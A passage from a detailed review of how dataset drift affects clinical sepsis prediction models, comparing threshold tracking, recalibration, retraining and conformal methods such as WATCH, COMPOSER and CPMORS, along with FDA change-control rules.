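The imported models fall short of the best local ones by 0.06 to 0.09, about as much as the Boston model lost over ten years. These gaps are only a rough guide to drift within one hospital, because they reflect differences between sites. Some of those differences may not be medical. Values for band neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, ran from 0 to 100% in one collection and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps because laboratories report them differently. If so, correcting the units would take much less work than building a new model.

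Drift doesn't always damage a model's ranking of patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the observed rates. Adjusting the threshold or the probabilities is enough to repair that kind of drift.

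### Why Michigan paused its sepsis alerts

The best-known case of a hospital reacting to drift is from April 2020, when the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product of the medical records company Epic Systems. It paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

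Two groups explain the rise in alerts differently. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts can't be used to tell how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

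The model was also doing badly before the pandemic. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63 on Michigan data from 2018 and 2019, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Part of the gap comes from a different definition of sepsis and from leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis during the rest of the stay. The model missed 67% of hospitalisations with sepsis, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Because the model was already performing poorly, the pause is weak evidence that drift ruined a good model, though it is good evidence that alarm load can become unbearable within weeks.

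A sensitivity tracker would hardly have helped. Its update has no term for false alarms, and a hospital with 200 septic cases a year confirms only about 12 in three weeks. Even if the model caught all 12, a tracker with a 90% target and a learning rate of 0.05 would raise the alarm threshold by only 0.06.

### What a threshold can't change

An alarm threshold splits patients, ranked by risk score, into two groups. Moving the threshold changes how many patients are above it but not their order. AUROC depends only on that order, so updating the threshold cannot raise it.

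The cost is easy to calculate if the risk scores of septic and non-septic windows form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1 on some suitable scale. Let d be the distance between their centres, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to d = 1.47, and one of 0.75 to d = 0.95. To catch 80% of septic windows, the alarm threshold must lie 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of the septic curve. The false positive rate is then Φ(0.84 − d). The table assumes that 2% of windows are septic.

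| AUROC and policy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Flagged windows per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 80% | 27% | 5.8% | 277 |
| 0.75, hold sensitivity | 80% | 46% | 3.5% | 462 |
| 0.75, hold false positives | 63% | 27% | 4.6% | 274 |

After the model has drifted, a tracker can hold either sensitivity or the false positive rate at its old level, but not both. If the hospital holds sensitivity at 80%, staff get two thirds more alarms and catch no more septic windows than before. If it holds the false positive rate instead, the model misses 37% of septic windows, up from 20%.

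For drift as large as that in the Boston data, moving the threshold is a poor substitute for updating the model. By the same approximation, restoring the old model to its original 65% sensitivity in 2017–2019 would raise false alarms from 32 to about 39 per 100 admissions. Matching the 76% sensitivity of the model trained on data up to 2016 would raise them to about 51, while the newer model produces 29.

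Separate thresholds can repair slightly more drift than a single one. Suppose a new laboratory analyser raises every risk score on one of two equal wards by one standard deviation. The AUROC for the two wards combined falls from 0.85 to 0.82, but it stays at 0.85 within each ward. Giving each ward its own alarm threshold removes the whole loss of discrimination.

### Tracking, recalibration, reweighting or retraining

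| Method | What it needs | What it can restore | What it leaves damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold tracking | Confirmed outcomes, one at a time | Sensitivity or coverage | Ranking, and the meaning of the risk score |
| Recalibration | A batch of recent patients with outcomes | Agreement between predicted and observed risk | Ranking |
| Reweighting the calibration data | Recent measurements, without outcomes | Coverage, if only the mix of patients changed | Ranking, and coverage if the relation to the outcome changed |
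| Retraining | Thousands of recent stays with outcomes, and a fresh validation | Ranking, as far as the measurements allow | Whatever is wrong with the labels |

Recalibration usually fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces each patient's log-odds of sepsis with a + b × (old log-odds). If b is positive, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model moved from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate to one with a 20% rate. If septic and non-septic patients each look the same as before, recalibration should multiply all the odds by 2.25, which turns a predicted risk of 10% into 20%. A sensitivity tracker would make no correction, because the model still flags the same share of septic patients. The displayed risk would therefore stay too low, which matters if clinicians read the number.

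Reweighting doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but the evidence for methods that use only unlabelled data from the new period is discouraging. Guo and colleagues tested a related but different approach, in which several algorithms used up to 1,500 unlabelled admissions from 2017–2019 to train networks to represent earlier and later patients similarly. On the 100-admission measure, the algorithm they report in detail missed three septic patients and raised 28 false alarms, while a model trained in the ordinary way on the same older data missed three and raised 29.

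Retraining is the only one of the four that can improve the ranking, and the best method depends on the amount of local data. Tranchellini and colleagues compared five strategies: using the imported model unchanged, training it further on local data, training a new model on local data alone, pooling both datasets, and supervised domain adaptation, which trains on both datasets while encouraging the network to represent them similarly. Retraining the imported model worked best with up to 8,000 local stays, domain adaptation between 8,000 and 32,000, and pooling or purely local training above that. Fine-tuning, the usual choice in earlier work, consistently did worse.

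A 20-bed unit with an average stay of four days admits about 1,800 patients a year, so it needs more than four years to collect 8,000 stays. By then the oldest records may be out of date. For a single hospital, the realistic option is usually to retrain a model developed elsewhere.

Retraining has its own risks. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new patients gets worse at rare conditions it used to recognise. The new labels may also be affected by the old model's alarms. The old alarm threshold won't suit the new model's scores, and a tracker that learns from 200 cases a year would take months to find the right value, so the hospital should set a new one from validation data when it switches models. Resetting the threshold weakens the long-run guarantee only slightly. In the telescoping sum, moving it by hand from 0.36 to 0.50 at a learning rate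 of 0.05 loosens the bound by 0.14/0.05, or 2.8 missed cases.

### How tracking can hide decay

With a fixed alarm threshold, sensitivity falls when a model becomes worse at recognising septic patients. In the bell-curve example, a fall in the septic patients' scores that lowers the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.75 also lowers sensitivity from 80% to 63%, while the number of alarms hardly changes. A tracker brings sensitivity back to 80% but produces many more alarms, so a hospital that monitors only sensitivity would not notice that the model has become worse.

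The next table shows the results for a hospital in five situations, once its tracker has settled at 80% sensitivity. Shifts are in standard deviations of the risk score.

| What changed | Alarm threshold | Sensitivity | Windows flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | stays | 80% | 28% | 5.8% |
| Septic patients' scores fell by 0.51 | falls | 80% | 46% | 3.5% |
| Other patients' scores rose by 0.51 | stays | 80% | 46% | 3.5% |
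| All scores rose by 0.51 | rises | 80% | 28% | 5.8% |
| Sepsis became half as common | stays | 80% | 27% | 2.9% |

Threshold movement is the most obvious thing to monitor, but it is unreliable by itself. When scores rise only among patients without sepsis, the false positive rate goes from 27% to 46% and the threshold doesn't move, because the tracker updates only on septic cases. When all scores rise together, the threshold moves a lot even though the model is no worse. A steady trend in the threshold is a reason to investigate, but a stable threshold doesn't prove that the model still works well.

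Alarm load separates those two cases, and a hospital can see it change within days because measuring it doesn't require outcomes. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote both accounts of the Michigan pause, called for a way to anticipate periods of high alert volume, as quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. But a rise in alarms can also mean that more patients are ill. And when sepsis becomes half as common, alarm load barely changes while the share of correct alarms falls by half, which a hospital can detect only from confirmed outcomes.

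Set size is useful to monitor if the hospital tracks a separate threshold for each outcome. With a 90% coverage target for both outcomes, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 gives 33% of windows a set containing both "sepsis" and "no sepsis". At an AUROC of 0.75, that share rises to 53%, while coverage stays at 90% for each outcome. The share increases when the model ranks sepsis above non-sepsis less reliably, whichever group's scores moved, but it does not change when all scores shift equally.

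Monitoring coverage separately for each outcome is essential if the tracker uses one threshold for all windows, because overall coverage can then be on target even when the model misses every septic patient. If each outcome has its own tracker, coverage for each returns to target by design, and a gap mainly shows that the tracker is lagging. Coverage in groups without their own tracker, such as patients with low risk scores, is then more informative.

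The most direct check is to recompute the AUROC from the raw risk scores, which the tracker does not change. At 200 septic cases a year, three months provides about 50 cases, which gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.03 if each case is counted once. That is usually enough to detect a fall from 0.85 to 0.75, but not a fall of 0.03. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest non-statistical sources of warning, such as notices of record-system updates and new laboratory assays, and an easy way for clinicians to report predictions that look wrong.

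### WATCH, a test that raises an alarm

A tracker adjusts to drift and a monitor should report it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to do both by adapting to mild changes in the patients and raising an alarm when adaptation fails. The method builds on conformal test martingales, which turn the search for drift into a betting game:

1. Compare the nonconformity score of the latest outcome with the calibration scores. The p-value is the share of scores at least as large, so an unusually bad prediction has a p-value near 0.
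2. Bet on the next p-value. A bet on small values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. That is 1.45 for a p-value of 0.05 and 0.55 for one of 0.95.
3. Raise an alarm when the money reaches c times the starting amount.

If the data are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the bet neither gains nor loses on average. The probability that the money ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts. If the alarm is raised at c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. After a serious shift, 13 p-values of 0.05 in a row would be enough to raise the alarm if all the money were bet on small values. In practice, the method bets some of the money on small values and some on large values, and holds the rest back.

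The ordinary version of this test reacts to any change, including harmless ones. If a hospital starts admitting more young adults, whose sepsis risk is low and easy to predict, coverage may even improve, but the p-values are no longer uniform and the test can raise an alarm. WATCH therefore runs a second betting game that uses only the patients' measurements. When this second game detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration scores to match the new patients. If the weights are right and the relation between measurements and outcome is unchanged, the p-values become uniform again and the main test raises no alarm.

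The two tests together also suggest the cause of an alarm. If only the main test raises one, the relation between measurements and outcome has probably changed. If both do, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the patients have changed too much for weights to correct. This rule could mislead in a case like COVID-19, which changed the patients and, according to Finlayson and colleagues, what a fever indicated at the same time.

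In one experiment on medical expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless change in the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 outcomes. The ordinary test raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH narrowed its intervals and raised no alarm. The researchers then changed the relation between inputs and outcome and measured the average number of outcomes before an alarm, with the chance of a false alarm set at 1%. They compared WATCH with a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tests the miss rate directly.

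| Data | WATCH | Testing the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage largely disappeared under a looser standard that allows one false alarm per 20,000 outcomes on average. Under that standard, WATCH needed 156 outcomes to raise an alarm on the bicycle data, and the other method needed 154.

None of these experiments involves sepsis, which appears in the paper only as an illustration with synthetic data. If the delays carried over to a unit with 1,800 admissions a year, and each admission counted once, an alarm would come three to six weeks after the change, plus the time needed to obtain labels. Counting every hourly window would be faster, but one badly predicted patient could then set off a false alarm, as with DriftOCP. Rare outcomes are also harder to monitor, because most p-values don't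 change if the model gets worse only for septic patients. A separate test among septic cases would detect the change clearly, but 116 cases take seven months to accumulate.

Early versions of the paper also omitted a condition its general theorem requires, that the next observation may depend on the earlier values but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The version of the method they tested meets the condition whenever its own assumptions hold, so the experimental results stand.

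WATCH works well with quantile tracking because its p-values are computed from the nonconformity scores, not the tracked threshold. The test can therefore still detect drift while a tracker keeps coverage on target.

### Automatic changes under US device rules

A manufacturer that wants to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a law of December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and once FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no further submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for devices that use AI. Under the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined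 Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, a plan should still describe the changes, give the method for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, note that the guidance also covers when a change still triggers a new submission. Plans are optional, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript. A manufacturer can submit each significant change separately instead, but this would be impractical for a threshold that moves after every case.

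The 2024 text explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically, which FDA calls continuous learning. FDA says it will consider plans for these changes based partly on the device's risks, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. Manufacturers must also state in the plan whether a change applies everywhere or differs between sites. A tracker that learns from each hospital's own cases would produce a different alarm threshold in each, so manufacturers should explain in the plan which local conditions justify the differences and how often updates occur.

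One of FDA's hypothetical examples is similar to a sepsis alarm. A manufacturer of intensive care software that sounds an alarm for physiological instability plans to retrain its model to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity within a stated margin of the original. If the new model passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The manufacturer would need a new submission to claim that the software predicts instability before it begins, because the plan didn't cover that claim.

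FDA's questions for such plans include how the manufacturer will check that performance in one area, such as sensitivity, does not cause unacceptable losses in another, such as specificity. This would be hard to answer for a sensitivity tracker, which guarantees sensitivity without limiting the loss of specificity. A plan could address the question with a cap on alarm load, a regular AUROC check and a rule for returning to an earlier version, which FDA also asks about.

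The suggested limits on the threshold conflict with the coverage guarantee, which requires the threshold to move freely. If the alarm threshold cannot go below 0.2, the system will miss every septic patient with a lower risk score, however many there are. Storing the unrestricted value doesn't prevent these misses, but it shows how far they exceed the target. For example, if that value has fallen from 0.40 to −0.10 at a learning rate of 0.05, the system has missed ten more cases than the target allows. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger a review of the model.

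According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic's sepsis tool did not have to go through FDA review before hospitals used it, and no formal system monitored its performance across sites. US law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes which kinds qualify for the exclusion. A hospital using such software has to set its own limits on how far the threshold may move and decide who can switch off the alarms.

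## What have studies of conformal sepsis models found?

None of the studies below tests quantile tracking on sepsis risk scores, either on stored records or on a ward. COMPOSER and a model that predicts death from sepsis use fixed thresholds. Sepsyn-OLCP updates as patients arrive, but it uses a different method, and its evaluation did not include coverage. The studies still provide evidence on how well conformal methods work at a second hospital and how they affect false alarms.

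### How COMPOSER screens out unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER uses fixed thresholds. Shashikumar and colleagues trained the model at UC San Diego Health, froze it, and applied it to later patients there and to patients at Emory University Hospital. The study covers 515,720 patients.

Each hour, the conformal part of COMPOSER checks whether a patient resembles the training data before the model gives a risk score. It doesn't produce prediction sets.

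1. Scale down old measurements. At the initial setting, a value from 24 hours ago counts 54% as much as a fresh one, and training then adjusts this rate for each variable.
2. Condense the inputs into 40 numbers with a neural network.
3. Compare these numbers with a stored group of septic examples and a stored group of non-septic ones. The nonconformity score is high if the patient has little in common with the group.
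4. For each group, compute a p-value, which is the share of stored examples with a score at least as high as the patient's.
5. If both p-values are 0.05 or lower, label the window indeterminate and give no risk score.

Suppose there are 1,000 septic examples and 1,000 non-septic ones. If 30 of the septic examples and 80 of the non-septic ones are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.08. The patient passes because of the non-septic p-value, 0.08.

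If the septic group were a random sample of septic windows, about 5% of new septic windows would fail the comparison with it, so at most about 5% would fail both comparisons. In fact, 12.4% to 13.9% failed both in intensive care and 6.5% to 9.9% in emergency departments. Drift can't fully explain the excess, because one intensive care cohort and one emergency department cohort were random samples of patients from the training hospital.

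A more likely reason is that Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples by searching for the best limits on missing data and prediction error, rather than at random. Ordinary patients look unusual compared with cases that have little missing data and accurate predictions. The 0.05 is therefore a tuning setting and doesn't guarantee any error rate.

Non-septic windows were indeterminate about twice as often as septic ones, at 24.6% to 27.8% in intensive care and 13.6% to 16.1% in emergency departments. Across all cohorts, the indeterminate shares were roughly 20% for non-septic patients and 8% for septic patients. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients had every septic window rejected.

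### COMPOSER at a second hospital

Shashikumar and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds to give 80% sensitivity on the training data. The table shows the results on other data, counted by hourly window.

| Patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego intensive care, test | 0.953 | 80.1% | 93.0% | 38.0% |
| San Diego intensive care, later | 0.953 | 79.3% | 93.6% | 35.5% |
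| Emory intensive care | 0.925 | 78.9% | 90.7% | 24.3% |
| San Diego emergency, test | 0.945 | 78.1% | 93.5% | 20.1% |
| San Diego emergency, later | 0.940 | 80.0% | 92.4% | 20.8% |
| Emory emergency | 0.938 | 70.5% | 94.7% | 13.4% |

The model's performance did not decline in the later San Diego cohorts, but these cover only August 2019 to February 2020, which is too short a period to show how several years of drift would affect it.

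Sensitivity in Emory's emergency departments was almost ten percentage points below the intended 80%. The model still ranked patients well there, with an AUROC nearly as high as in San Diego. The low sensitivity, together with the highest specificity in the table, shows that the alarm threshold was too high for that hospital. Quantile tracking corrects this kind of error. A tracker with a learning rate of 0.05 that counted each of the cohort's 14,454 septic patients once would finish within 0.15 percentage points of its sensitivity target, so these stored records would be ample for a first test.

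Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate windows and updating the model when it changes. This would have given little warning at Emory, where the share varied by only a few percentage points between the three emergency cohorts, although sensitivity fell well below its target in one of them. The share can miss such a drop because a patient who resembles the patients used to build the model can still get a risk score that is slightly too low.

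The sensitivities in the table may also overstate how many septic windows the model catches. They cover about 4.9 million windows, although the study made predictions for more than 6 million. The difference is about the size of the indeterminate share, so the table probably leaves out the indeterminate windows. If so, the model flagged only about 70% of all septic windows in intensive care, because 13% were indeterminate and it flagged 80% of the rest. The results are better when counted by patient. In every cohort, the model gave at least one correct alarm for more than 90% of septic patients.

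### Did conformal prediction reduce false alarms?

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by an ordinary neural network. On a 20-bed unit, that would be about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142.

The 85% cut in false alarms is hard to reconcile with the positive predictive values, which were 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. The fixed sensitivity implies that both models caught the same number of septic windows, so the cut should have raised the positive predictive value from 23% to about 67%. The two measures must count alarms differently, perhaps because of the six-hour silence after each alarm. The positive predictive value, which barely improved, is the better measure of how often nurses responding to an alarm would find a septic patient.

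The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conformal screening step. COMPOSER also scales old measurements differently from the ordinary network, and either feature could have helped. A fair test would run COMPOSER with and without the screening step, and count both the false alarms the step prevents and the septic patients it causes the model to miss.

Some of the false alarms were still useful, because about half were for patients who had at least one of six conditions within 72 hours, such as a suspected infection without organ failure or a need for mechanical ventilation.

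In the later San Diego cohorts, COMPOSER's median alarm preceded clinical suspicion of sepsis by 8.4 hours in intensive care but only one hour in emergency departments. For Epic's commercial model, the figures were 3.5 hours and about six minutes. UC San Diego Health went on to use COMPOSER in emergency departments, where it gave less warning.

### What happened when nurses got the alerts

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. They tested the alert as a whole, so they did not compare a fixed threshold with an online one or measure coverage.

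The COMPOSER study covers 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before the model's launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it, ending in April 2023. COMPOSER sent its alerts to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. It sent about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses answered more than half of them by selecting the reply that they would notify a doctor immediately.

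Boussina and colleagues fitted a time-series model to data from before launch and used it to forecast what would have happened without the alerts. Bundle compliance in the table is the share of patients who received all the recommended early sepsis care, such as timely antibiotics and lactate tests.

| Outcome | Before launch | Forecast without alerts (95% interval) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
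| Death in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Bundle compliance | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4%) | 84.6% |
| Fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% (48.9–58.8%) | 59.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |

The headline result is that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast, or 22 fewer deaths in five months. Observed mortality fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, and the other 1.1 points are a forecast rise that didn't happen. A rise was plausible, since the period after launch was mostly winter. But the observed fall is smaller than its standard error of about one point, so the case for fewer deaths depends heavily on the forecast being right.

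The evidence for better treatment is stronger than the evidence for lower mortality. Compliance before launch was almost identical to the forecast, so the five-point gain hardly depends on the forecast. Compliance also rose in both departments, while mortality fell significantly in only one.

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of anything else that changed in the same months. Boussina and colleagues knew of no other improvement project at the time, but they had no comparison group because all their emergency departments used the model. They also note that a new alert may work partly by reminding staff about sepsis, an effect that could wear off.

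Another problem is that alerts can change who counts as septic. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before launch and 7.9 after it, or about 110 extra patients over the 145 days. If all of these were mildly ill patients who would have survived anyway, mortality among the rest was 10.5%, about the same as before. This is only a possibility, because winter could also explain the extra cases, and septic patients were about as ill on average in both periods by SOFA score and other measures.

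Boussina and colleagues found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical values, their regression predicts 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse made that promise and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses call doctors about patients who look infected, and those patients would probably have got antibiotics sooner anyway. The study didn't examine patients without sepsis, so it can't show whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

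*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, notes that few medical AI models get beyond tests on stored data and even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in randomised trials. Such trials are feasible for sepsis alerts, however. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 142 patients in which a different algorithm reduced deaths in hospital.

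The San Diego group has since added a large language model to COMPOSER. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe the combined system in *Development and Prospective Implementation of a Large Language Model based System*. *COMPOSER-LLM*, the group's account of the work, explains that a language model can read doctors' and nurses' notes, which contain much that laboratory results and vital signs leave out. The addition gives the system more information about each patient rather than updating a threshold.

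UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) describes a randomised trial in the same health system that used language models to assess the care that emergency patients with severe sepsis had received. The trial involved 66 senior emergency doctors between December 2024 and July 2025, and tested whether measuring quality in near real time improves compliance with the treatment bundle. It didn't test early warnings, so it doesn't provide the missing test of COMPOSER.

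### What Sepsyn-OLCP updates

Sepsyn-OLCP comes closest to an online conformal method for sepsis, at least by name, since "OLCP" stands for online learning and conformal prediction. But it does not use quantile tracking and has no learning rate for a threshold, so it does not use the reversed formula that a survey attributes to it.

Zhou and colleagues compute an interval for how well each of several sepsis models will do on the next patient. They then use these intervals in a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options of uncertain quality, to pick a model.

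The interval component adapts EnbPI. It trains many copies of a model on random resamples of the data, and calculates the error on each past case using copies that did not train on that case. The interval runs from a low quantile to a high quantile of the latest errors, added to the current prediction. The collection of errors moves forward with time, so the interval can adapt to drift, but nothing corrects it if it keeps missing. (The printed algorithm takes its quantiles over the whole test period, which would include future patients. This may be a misprint.)

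The bandit then works as follows, with invented intervals for the reward that each model will earn:

| Model | Interval | Width | Best rival's upper end minus own lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Model A is the least risky choice because it has the smallest number in the last column. The strongest alternative is B, whose interval has the highest upper end. The algorithm picks whichever of the two has the wider interval, here B, because trying it will provide more information. A wide interval therefore makes a model more likely to be used, whereas in an alarm system it would be a reason for caution.

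Zhou and colleagues tested the system on the PhysioNet Challenge data, with 2,000 patients for training and 500 for testing, half of them septic. A neural network alone had an AUROC of 0.65, and the system reached 0.73 to 0.74 with four other models to choose from. Much of that gain came from adding XGBoost, a standard method that combines decision trees, which had an AUROC of 0.717 by itself. No combination exceeded 0.742.

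Other measures were less favourable. A random forest alone was right in 89% of windows but identified none of the septic ones, so its F-measure, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was zero. A single decision tree had the best F-measure in the study, 0.158, which no combination exceeded. The tree also scored highest on the challenge's measure of clinical usefulness, which rewards early warnings and penalises late or false ones.

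Zhou and colleagues did not evaluate coverage or count false alarms. They varied α from 0.05 to 0.25, but only to see how it affected the choice of models. A lower α gives wider intervals under their formula, since an interval has to contain 95% of the past errors when α = 0.05 and only 75% when α = 0.25. They write that a lower α gives narrower intervals, so their explanation of why cautious settings worked well for some combinations needs revising.

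The intervals also have a weaker guarantee than quantile tracking. The bound on their coverage error assumes that the models estimate the reward accurately, and drift is likely to break that assumption. Sepsyn-OLCP is best seen as a way of choosing between sepsis models, and its results are not evidence for or against a moving threshold.

### Predicting who will die of sepsis

The clearest measurements of coverage come from CPMORS, a model with a fixed threshold for each outcome. It predicts which septic patients in intensive care will die in hospital, using data from their first day. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues trained it on 13,397 patients from MIMIC-IV, calibrated it on another 3,349, and tested it on further MIMIC-IV patients and on patients from eICU, which covers many other US hospitals.

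The calibration is label-conditional, with a target of 90% for each outcome in this table:

| Result | MIMIC-IV, 4,187 patients | eICU, 10,362 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.858 | 0.800 |
| Outcomes missed, all patients | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Outcomes missed, patients who died | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Outcomes missed, survivors | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Patients given both answers | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Single answers that were wrong | 14.8% | 19.2% |

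Coverage held up fairly well in eICU, although 93 of the 103 input variables differed significantly between the two datasets. That result is an experimental finding, because the proof that the method is valid requires exchangeability, which a move to other hospitals breaks. Yang and colleagues nevertheless call the method mathematically proven to be valid and stress the importance of this for use across hospitals. How well coverage held up also depended on the chosen confidence level. At 85% confidence, the sets missed 17.1% of eICU outcomes instead of the intended 15%.

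The main harm from moving from MIMIC-IV to eICU was an increase in the number of patients given both answers, whom CPMORS flags for a clinician to review. The model was worse at telling the two groups apart, which raised the share of flagged patients by nine percentage points. At 95% confidence, the share was 49.5% in MIMIC-IV and 62.7% in eICU. An online tracker could have closed the 1.8-point gap in coverage, but only by sending even more patients to review.

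The predictive value of "death" was again far below the coverage target. Of the patients for whom the model predicted only "death", 52% died in MIMIC-IV and 46% died in eICU. Predictions of only "survival" were much more reliable, with 3.5% of those patients dying in MIMIC-IV and 5.0% in eICU.

The study's one technical flaw is that Yang and colleagues also used the calibration patients to tune the model's settings, so those patients were no longer exchangeable with new ones. This seems to have done little harm at 90% confidence, but it may partly explain why, at 99.9%, the prediction sets missed 1.1% of outcomes in MIMIC-IV, about eleven times the 0.1% target.

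### Fewer errors, or errors under another name?

Yang and colleagues report that CPMORS made 438 errors in MIMIC-IV, while the same model without conformal prediction made 1,449. They chose the ordinary model's cut-off so that both versions missed the same 77 deaths. The whole difference therefore lies in how the two versions treat survivors:

| Survivors in MIMIC-IV | One cut-off | CPMORS |
|---|---|---|
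| Labelled "death" | 1,372 | 361 |
| Given both answers | 0 | 1,012 |
| Total | 1,372 | 1,373 |

CPMORS moved about a thousand false alarms into the review group, where they no longer counted as errors. Similarly, a single cut-off flagged 614 of the patients who died, while CPMORS labelled 397 of them "death" and sent 217 to review, for the same total.

The split can still help if staff treat the groups differently. In MIMIC-IV, patients labelled only "death" were about three times as likely to die as patients in the review group, so doctors could see them first. But knowing that a patient is in the review group adds very little to what a doctor would know from the average death rate. The group's death rate in MIMIC-IV was 17.7%, compared with 16.5% for all test patients. In eICU, where the group included nearly two fifths of patients, both rates were 17.0%.

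Yang and colleagues defend the reviews by pointing out that survivors in this group developed kidney injury more often than survivors with a correct single answer. The difference was small (22.4% against 20.2% in MIMIC-IV), but this group's stays in intensive care were clearly longer, with a median of 89 hours compared with 55.

A deep learning model from 2024 predicts sepsis in patients outside intensive care, where staff take measurements less often. Its developers trained it on 83,813 patients from MIMIC-IV and reported AUROCs of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99 for predictions 24, 12 and 6 hours before sepsis. In an external test, conformal prediction reduced false alarms by 57% for the six-hour predictions. The abstract does not mention online updating. Conformal models can reduce false alarms by leaving some patients undecided, so the value of the 57% reduction depends on how many patients, especially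 septic ones, this model left undecided.

The external test used eICU, a collection of intensive care stays, so it is also a doubtful test of a model for ordinary wards. The AUROC of 0.99 is another reason for caution, because it is far above what most sepsis models achieve. A figure that high can occur when the inputs already reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, or when the non-septic patients in the test were unusually easy to recognise. A silent trial on a ward would show whether the model performs as well there.

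### The problem of one small calibration set

A fixed threshold has another weakness, even without drift. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues against the common claim that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size, because the guarantee is only an average over calibration sets and a hospital seldom recalibrates.

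They demonstrated this on microscope images of bowel tissue, which a model classified into nine tissue types. They calibrated the model many times on small sets of images and measured the coverage from each set. With a 90% target, average coverage was above 90% at every set size, but 19% of the sets with only ten images gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared with 200 images.

The result matches the Beta distribution of coverage for split conformal prediction. With ten calibration scores and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten. Coverage is below 85% if all ten scores fall within the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%.

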